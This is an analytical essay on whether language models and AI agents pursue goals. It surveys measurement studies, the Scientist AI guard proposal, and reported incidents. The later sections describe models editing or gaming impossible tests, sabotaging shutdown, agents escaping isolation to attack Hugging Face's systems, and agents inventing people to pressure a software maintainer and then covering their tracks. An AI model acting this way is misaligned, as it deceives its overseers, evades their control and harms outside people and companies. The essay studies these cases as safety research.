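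But a tax program could pass a small version of the test too, if a programmer made it compare each payment with the amount it calculated and correct for any difference. The program would then adapt to the doubling fault, but not to a fault that sent the money to the wrong country. It seems more useful to ask how many kinds of change a system can adapt to than whether it is an agent. For someone designing a barrier, the relevant change is the barrier. A model that tries another route when the usual one fails needs stronger containment than one that repeats the same request, even if its weights never change.

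Kenton and colleagues also acknowledge that their results depend on which parts of the world the description includes. A model that outputs one word at a time may not adapt to anything, but the same model adapts a great deal once it is connected to tools and can see the results of its actions. Someone who tests only the model could miss that an AI agent built from it is goal-directed.

None of these accounts tests for feeling or responsibility. A real mouse presumably feels hungry, but a robot that adapted in the same way would get the same result.

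### Measuring goal-directedness in language models

Poor performance does not show that a system lacks a goal, because it may be trying and failing. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare what a model achieves with what its abilities would allow:

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) ÷ (best score its abilities allow − random score)

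In one of the tasks, a model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks, using an inexact measuring tool. Suppose (again with invented figures) that random choices give an average height of 15 cm, and that the model reaches 17 cm but could reach 18 cm if it measured as carefully as it does when measuring is its only task. Its goal-directedness is then 2/3.

Most of the models tested in early 2025 did not make full use of their abilities. All of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance somewhat, though not to the level its abilities allowed. This is more evidence against Al's comparison of AI systems to cars.

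Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, examined a model's internals as well as its behaviour. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, move through grids towards a goal square. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from open floors to mazes. The researchers used ten random grids for each combination of size and layout, and the model attempted each grid ten times. The model could see the whole grid, so the researchers could check whether each move was on a shortest route.

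The proportion of best moves fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and from 100% on open floors to 66.6% in mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference. This suggests the model was responding to the goal's location rather than just favouring directions it had learned.

In another version of the task, a locked door blocked the way and the model first had to fetch a key. It succeeded every time. But when the researchers removed the door and left the now useless key, the model still picked it up in 17% of its attempts. Three quarters of its mistaken moves were towards the key, though some of these would have happened by chance. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned in training that keys matter in games. If so, a person who gives a model a goal cannot assume that nothing else affects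 what it does.

Arghal and colleagues also trained small networks to reconstruct the model's picture of the grid from the model's internal activity. These networks identified roughly 70 to 75% of squares correctly. They placed the model and the goal near their true positions, but did worse at locating walls. On average, about 58% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid would have been right on the reconstructed one. The researchers conclude that many of the model's errors came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

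This conclusion is plausible but needs more support. The model's moves matched the real grid better than the reconstructed one, which is odd if the model was using the reconstructed grid to choose its moves. The researchers suggest that forcing each reconstruction to show one exact position for the goal lost some information. But changing the model's activity in a single layer did not change its moves, so the study has not shown that the reconstructed grid caused them.

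These studies measured how well models pursue a goal in their instructions, which is different from having goals of their own. *Read and Ignore* (2026) reports running ten language models in simulated public-service settings without giving them an objective. The models explored their surroundings in 84.1% of 93,594 turns. This is weak evidence about whether they had goals, because exploration could serve a goal or be a common way to continue when there are no instructions.

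### The case against agency in language models

One objection is that "agent" misdescribes a language model. Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik and colleagues argued in *Science* in 2025 that large models are mainly cultural and social technologies, which let people use information that others have accumulated. On this view, a model that explains how to treat a burn is more like a library than a doctor. The library contains advice from people who cared about burn victims, but does not care about them. Everitt and colleagues mention this view and leave open whether language models are best understood as agents.

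The comparison works well for a model that only answers questions, but it doesn't rule out goal-directedness. Farrell and colleagues also compare large models to markets and bureaucracies, and organisations can adapt to achieve their goals. One of Kenton and colleagues' first examples of an agent is a firm that sets its prices to maximise profit. So a social technology can also be an agent in the weakest sense.

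In 2023, Murray Shanahan and colleagues compared language models to actors. A model trained to continue human writing can produce the words of a kind nurse in one conversation and a ruthless banker in the next. They argued that the goals the text expresses belong to the character being played, so it is a mistake to attribute them to the model.

This is a strong argument against taking a model's promises at face value. An actor who promises on stage to repay a debt does not owe anyone money. If a model's "I promise" is also part of a performance, it does not create the kind of commitment that Hawley thinks trust requires.

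That the model is only playing a character is a much weaker argument for thinking it harmless. If an actor playing a pickpocket really takes someone's wallet, the wallet is still gone. Shanahan and colleagues themselves warned that a model which only plays a character trying to survive could do real damage if it had the means to act. Someone designing a barrier needs to know whether the model, in character, will try another route when one is blocked.

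Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object more generally that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They also use the example of a mouse looking for cheese in a grid. If there is no cheese, wandering at random is as good as any other search, so a measure based on the best strategy cannot distinguish a searching mouse from an aimless one. If the mouse does go to the cheese, its goal might be that piece, any cheese, or any food. Adding a second mouse makes measurement harder, because each mouse's best move may depend on what the other will do, and the calculations quickly become unmanageable. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a goal-directedness score measures only how well a particular formal model fits a system.

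Their objections apply equally to mice, so they aren't saying that language models in particular lack goals. But the objections do show that we should be careful about generalising from tests like Arghal and colleagues'. A mouse that wants cheese and a mouse that wants any food behave the same way in a grid where cheese is the only food, but differently in a grocery shop.

But someone who has to contain a system can often ask a narrower question than what its deeper goal is. In one of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples, a language model tries to stop administrators from getting access to its weights. An administrator can test whether it tries a second method after she blocks the first. She doesn't need to know whether its deeper goal is secrecy or staying in operation, though knowing would help her predict what it might do on another server.

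### Lack of goals as a reason to rely on a system

On agent-centred accounts, nobody can trust AI because it lacks agency. AI safety researchers often treat this lack as an advantage. The two views are compatible, because the researchers mean only that machines should not be goal-directed.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, set out the safety argument in 2012, when he criticised a research group for overlooking what he called *tool AI*. His example was Google Maps, which works out a good route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to follow it. An agent would work out the best action and carry it out. Karnofsky thought that even a very capable AI could work like Google Maps, showing people its results and reasons and leaving the action to them.

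People can catch the mistakes of a tool like this only if they understand what it shows them. A driver can see that a route goes through a lake, but she could not check a 10,000-step plan for reorganising a hospital the same way. If she approved it anyway, the result might differ little from letting the AI act by itself.

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the essayist Gwern Branwen replied that tools would lose out to agents. His economic argument is that a person who has to approve every action is slow and expensive. A trading firm that waits for someone to read each recommendation will lose to one whose program buys and sells by itself. His technical argument is that choosing actions also makes a system more intelligent. A program that can decide what to calculate next, or which examples to learn from, can learn faster than one limited to what its makers supply. So even people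 who only wanted good answers would have a reason to build something more like an agent.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, thinks economic pressure pushes software both towards and away from agency. She describes a range of systems that starts with an ordinary thermostat, then a thermostat that also controls the windows and, much further along, one that builds a mining empire to keep the room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. The extreme case is a *utility maximiser*, which always does whatever scores highest on a fixed measure of outcomes. Customers want systems that can work out how to achieve an objective, but not ones that would build a mining empire to do it. She notes that employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who help the company succeed in unexpected ways.

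Grace also imagines a household robot made from a huge number of rules, such as "if in the hallway, move north". It could keep a house tidy without looking for new ways to do so. If someone blocked the hallway and no rule covered that, it would stop. The robot would be useful, but a fixed barrier could contain it.

Since then, companies have started selling AI agents that book travel and write software, which supports Gwern's prediction about the direction of the market. This is also consistent with Grace's view, because she expected some demand for goal-directed systems and doubted only that it would favour the extreme ones. But she admits that buyers are likely to choose more agency than is good for everyone, because other people will suffer some of the side effects.

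### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and colleagues, proposes a more ambitious kind of tool, a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict the world but not pursue goals in it. One part would produce theories to account for the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, stating how uncertain each answer was.

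They propose three uses for the Scientist AI. Scientists could use it in their research, and AI developers could use it to help design safer versions of more powerful systems. It could also act as a guard on AI agents. Suppose an AI agent proposes to delete some files from a hospital's computers. The Scientist AI would estimate the probability that this would cause serious harm, and a conventional program would block the deletion if the estimate was above a limit the hospital had set.

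The proposal has to prevent training from giving the system goals. Kenton and colleagues describe how training could do so. Other researchers had suggested training a recommender system on clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of on real clicks, so that the system would have no incentive to change the user's opinions. But developers would normally build that model from records of how people reacted to earlier recommendations. If those recommendations had made people's views more extreme and their clicks easier to predict, the model could reflect that effect, and training could still favour recommendations that change people's minds.

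A question-answering system could develop the same problem if its developers rewarded answers that turned out to be correct. Suppose it predicts that a bank will fail, customers read this and withdraw their money, and the bank fails. Training would then reward an answer that helped cause what it predicted. Bengio and colleagues suggest using a training objective that does not depend on interactions with the world, and restricting the system to *counterfactual* questions, such as what would happen to the bank if nobody saw the answer. This should remove the reward for influencing events, as long as the developers keep the effects of earlier answers out of the training data.

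Even if this works, someone could turn the system into an agent. A short program could prompt it for the action most likely to make a company rich, carry out that action, feed back the result and prompt it again. The combination would adapt to obstacles even though the Scientist AI had no goals of its own. This weakens the claim that the technology is safe by design, because safety would also depend on controlling who could use it and what they could connect it to.

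Gwern's economic argument also applies here. A company might do without the guard if the guard made its AI agent slower than a competitor's, so the proposal may need laws or agreements that require companies to use one. The technical argument is harder to assess. If a system learns much better by choosing its own experiments, a Scientist AI that cannot do this may understand the world less well than the AI agents it is supposed to check.

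A guard without goals would have no motive to deceive the hospital, but it could still be wrong, as the sepsis program was. Before relying on a Scientist AI to approve deletions, the hospital would need to know how often that AI had classified harmful actions as safe, including after several earlier actions proposed by the same AI agent had been blocked.

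## What AI systems have done in tests and on live networks

When an AI agent does something its operator didn't want, Samuel would say that the program did what it was told, and somebody told it the wrong thing. Another explanation is that the system was pursuing a goal and changed its methods when the permitted ones failed. Researchers can compare these explanations by changing the instructions and the barriers, because each implies different behavior when a step is forbidden or blocked.

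### Tests that honest code cannot pass

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, gave eight language models programming tasks that they could not complete honestly. Each task had a written description of what the code should do and a set of automatic tests, which the researchers altered to contradict the description. For example, the description might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while one of the tests requires the function to report that 7 is not prime. The researchers told the models to follow the description and not to change the tests. A model that obeyed would fail the tests, so they counted every pass as cheating.

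When one expected result in a task's tests was changed to a wrong answer, OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76% of tasks in large software projects but only 2.9% of short tasks. Some models edited the tests, while others wrote code that gave the wrong answer only for the number being tested.

The researchers then varied the conditions. The table gives cheating rates for tasks whose tests contradicted each other.

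| Change | Tasks | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | Short | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | Short | o3 | over 85% | 33% |
| Stricter instructions | Large projects | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter instructions | Large projects | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Option to stop and call for a person | Large projects | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop and call for a person | Large projects | o3 | 49% | 12% |

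Under the loosest instructions, the models had to follow the description and pass every test, so a model that cheated still met one of the two requirements. When another version left out the requirement to pass the tests, GPT-5 and o3 still cheated more than 85% of the time on short tasks. Under the strictest version, the models had to stop if a test was wrong and not shape the code to fit it. GPT-5 almost always obeyed on short tasks but still cheated on more than half of the large projects.

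It is more informative to say that the model was trying to pass the tests in those cases, because "it did what it was told" can't explain them. That goal did not override everything, since GPT-5 usually stopped once it had a permitted way to stop. The goal may also be more of a habit than a plan. If training rewarded the model for code that passed tests, it may just keep producing whatever passes.

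One comparison bears on whether a fixed barrier will contain a system. The researchers let the models read the tests but not change them. This worked particularly well on Claude Opus 4.1, which had cheated mainly by editing tests. It did not stop other ways of cheating, which GPT-5 and o3 used more often. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but the models also did worse on ordinary tasks.

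The researchers changed one condition at a time, so they could identify the cause of each difference with some confidence. But they could not tell how often a model would cheat at a real company, where few tests are impossible to pass honestly and a colleague may read the code.

### Orders that conflict

Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut down their machine. OpenAI's o3 often sabotaged the shutdown, sometimes even after a warning that it should comply. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* offers a simpler explanation for what looks like a survival instinct: the model had been told both to finish the problems and to accept the shutdown, but not which took priority.

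The team ran a similar experiment on Google's model Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 attempts under each condition.

| Condition | Complied immediately |
|---|---|
| No advance warning about a shutdown | 7% |
| Told to comply if a shutdown message appears | 84% |
| Told that complying matters more than any other instruction | 100% |
| Told the same, and that a newer model will replace it after it is wiped | 100% |
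| Shutdown comes only after the problems are finished | 100% |

The 7% figure overstates the resistance, because the team counted a model as failing to comply if it did anything other than immediately ask for the next problem, such as trying to save its answers first. The perfect scores don't rule out occasional failures. By the calculation used for the phone company's filter, a failure rate of up to 0.3% is still plausible after 1,000 successes in a row.

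Palisade also tried clearer instructions, but some resistance remained. The DeepMind team tested Palisade's wording and also found it less effective than the team's own. The team concludes that the model is so sensitive to small differences in wording that this experiment provides little evidence about self-preservation. It considers accidents from ambiguous orders a greater risk than a model pursuing its own agenda, though it does not rule out a mild preference for staying on.

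A commenter on the team's post objected that the model may still have worked out that staying on would help it finish the task, and set that aside only because an explicit instruction took priority. Nobody can write an instruction against every harmful step that would help with some task. Another commenter replied that reasoning about one task is different from a general tendency to stay on, and that the experiment gives no evidence of such a tendency.

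In both accounts, the model was trying to finish the maths, a goal the user had given it. "It did what it was told" explains this experiment fairly well, provided one adds that the model was given two incompatible instructions.

### A warning from research on apes

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) warn researchers against mistakes like the survival-instinct reading. They compare studies of AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. They argue that the ape researchers attributed too many human traits to the animals, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory.

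Zhong and colleagues largely avoid the first two faults because they counted passes instead of guessing at motives, although "cheating" is a word for human conduct. A newer study, *SchemeArena* (2026), also varies the conditions separately. It examines whether reasoning about scheming leads to action, and whether the same actions occur without such reasoning. But its agents act in a fictional world, because a language model makes up the results whenever they use a tool.

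When a test has a fictional setting, it is hard to rule out that the model is role-playing. In a third of the attempts where Gemini had received no warning and failed to comply, its written reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. Among the smaller number of failures after a warning, 89% included this reasoning. The model may have been playing a character who has to solve a puzzle, as Shanahan and colleagues would suggest. Incidents on live networks are harder to dismiss as stories because they affect real people and companies.

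### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent had to use a known flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a secret piece of data. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to find out what the models could do.

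The most detailed outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack, a small share of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched.

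METR reported in August 2026 that, in the sample of transcripts it checked for this, agents often wrote that what they were doing was unintended. One agent noted that attacking outside systems was "outside intended scope", but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. These findings contradict Fortune's (2026) claim in July that the AI didn't know it was hacking, though not its claim that the AI "was just completing a task".

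No one at OpenAI had told the agents to do it either. Under their instructions, an agent was to use only the intended flaw and would fail if it used any other method. The agents also received requests and assignments from one another, which they may have treated as instructions, since a language model has no firm boundary between instructions and other text. But METR had an AI system classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and the system found an assignment or a division of labour among the reasons of only 25.

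Nearly all of them, 97, showed an interest in how the test was scored, and 89 were looking for solutions or for records of earlier attempts. METR estimates that the main motive was learning about the scoring for about 60% of them and finding solutions or records for about 30%. OpenAI says in its report on the incident that the agents were trying to find the solutions online.

METR's explanation fits better because, within hours of setting up the board, the agents had already worked out how to produce the data they were supposed to retrieve. They did not submit it, because they believed that an automated scorer would read their records and reject an answer obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI was not using such a scorer, so the agents could have passed without attacking anyone.

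This attack is the best evidence so far for describing AI agents as pursuing a goal. No one would have predicted it from the agents' instructions alone. Knowing that they were trying to get a passing score, and wrongly believed the scorer would check their methods, at least helps explain why they kept going after they had the answer. Dennett's intentional stance is meant to explain behavior in this way, by attributing beliefs and goals. The evidence doesn't settle exactly what the goal was, and METR notes that many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them.

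### Where the goal came from

Samuel might still say that people had put the goal in, and OpenAI's report partly supports this. In one training task, an agent had to make a social media post show a particular time, but the interface gave it no way to set one. The agent gained unauthorised control of the machine, changed the time and received a reward. OpenAI found that such behaviour increased during one of the training runs for the model mainly responsible for the attack. So people had partly caused the behaviour, but without meaning to, much as Samuel's program acquired weights that he had not chosen.

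The test also contained tasks that may have had no honest solution. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among these. The ratio of the two groups' chances of coming up there is

(93 ÷ 198) ÷ (7 ÷ 700) ≈ 47.

An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents that worked longer on a task were also more likely to join the board.

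OpenAI calls the incident an outlier caused by a rare combination of events. It later measured how often a model would compromise infrastructure in the same test, and found that the instructions and surrounding software ChatGPT uses could reduce the rate by a factor of more than 100. This is a good reason not to assume that the public product would behave the same way. But the impossible tasks may be the least unusual part of the combination. OpenAI says it is difficult to make sure every training task can be solved as intended, and people outside laboratories also give agents jobs that turn out to be impossible.

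OpenAI chose the dates that METR's investigation covered and could remove non-public information, although METR says that, except where it notes otherwise, nothing important to its conclusions was missing. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so they used AI agents for much of the reading. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR could not rule out that they gave a misleading picture. It found that they made mistakes and sometimes adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. The counts of motives are therefore rough, but it would take a very large error to read an instruction to use only the intended flaw as permission to attack Hugging Face.

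### What the agents wrote to one another

The transcripts contain much that looks like feeling and loyalty. An agent that found the message board wrote "OH MY GOD!" Others wrote about altruism and helping their peers. Some ran experiments that would give the group information but were likely to make them fail their own tasks.

One agent promised to run such an experiment and then tried to delay it by two hours. When another agent urged it to keep its promise, the first agent wrote that it would, though METR is not certain that it did. This is at least superficially what Hawley and Jones look for in someone who can be trusted, since the agent's reasons included the promise and the other agents' dependence on it. But OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate, and the agent may only have been playing the part of a loyal teammate. Even if it was keeping a promise, it had promised other agents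 that it would help them cheat on the test, which would hardly give OpenAI a reason to trust it.

The excitement is even weaker evidence of feeling, because people often write "OH MY GOD" when they discover something, and a model could have learned the phrase from them.

Some agents also wrote about ethics. One refused to join the attack because it was malicious. Another asked the board whether it could email a real researcher for access to some data, and dropped the idea when a third agent objected that this would manipulate a person. But agents that expressed doubts usually carried on. METR found only three to six that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. We would blame a person who wrote that an action was wrong and then did it, because we would assume she understood her own words. It is disputed whether the agents understood theirs, so quoting them can't show that they are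 morally responsible.

For someone designing a barrier, whether a system holds back matters more than how its restraint is explained. Written objections stopped a few actions, but they were far too unreliable to protect Hugging Face.

### Strangers on the internet

Later that month, agents in a test at AISI targeted members of the public. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which agents tried to solve a security challenge on a simulated network. In 10 of those runs, the agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

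| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several people and used them to pressure a maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A human reviewer refused the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

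The rate of about a fifth in the table is not a reliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 does this, because the runs were not independent. Most of the actions belonged to a single line of activity, and some agents reused accounts and materials that an earlier one had left behind. The other five models had no failures in a total of 44 runs, but even if those runs were independent, that result would not rule out a failure rate of more than 6%.

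AISI contributed to what happened by deliberately giving the agents internet access and turning off the developers' filters against misuse. No one had told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe it could solve the challenge only by going beyond its intended scope. Unlike the agents at OpenAI, AISI's agents did not break out of the isolated environment.

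The security expert Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls conduct like this "genie behavior". A genie grants a wish as worded and ignores what the person meant. The comparison fits AISI's case better than the attack on Hugging Face, where the agents violated the wording of their instructions as well as the intent. Samuel, who insisted that a machine is not a genie, could have said that AISI asked for a solution without ruling out fraud, and that the agents followed the request as worded.

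This explanation is incomplete, because in some runs the agents acted the same way even though they had the instructions they needed to solve the challenge properly. The instruction to "solve this challenge" also includes nothing about inventing people or hiding one's actions. AISI attributes these steps to persistent pursuit of the task and says deception emerged as a by-product. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the institute regarded this as the clearest example it had seen of sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour towards a real person without specific instructions to deceive.

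A year earlier, Summerfield and his colleagues at AISI had warned against attributing human traits to AI systems, and the institute is still careful about what the agents believed. It can't yet say when they understood that they were dealing with real people, or how far they thought the scenario was fictional. If they took the maintainer for a character in the test, they may not have intended deception, but he still experienced it, and his project needed the same protection either way.

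### Incidents that someone noticed

These incidents are not a random sample. AISI discovered its case because general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic. At OpenAI, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents in the same kind of test on 27 June, but the staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. Organisations with less monitoring may have missed similar conduct, and thousands of uneventful runs are never reported in the news. The incidents show that AI agents can behave this way outside a made-up setting, while experiments like that of Zhong and colleagues are better at showing which conditions make the behaviour more likely, but neither the incidents nor the experiments show how often it happens in ordinary use.

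Outside investigators have also examined very little of this. AISI said it intended to have METR review its case independently. METR has called for investigations into the causes of such incidents, and The Decoder lists what they should establish, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would reliably address it. METR spent six days at OpenAI but did not cover either question. Whether training rewarded the agents for going out of bounds matters a great deal for deciding whether it will happen again, but the claim that it did rests on OpenAI's own account.
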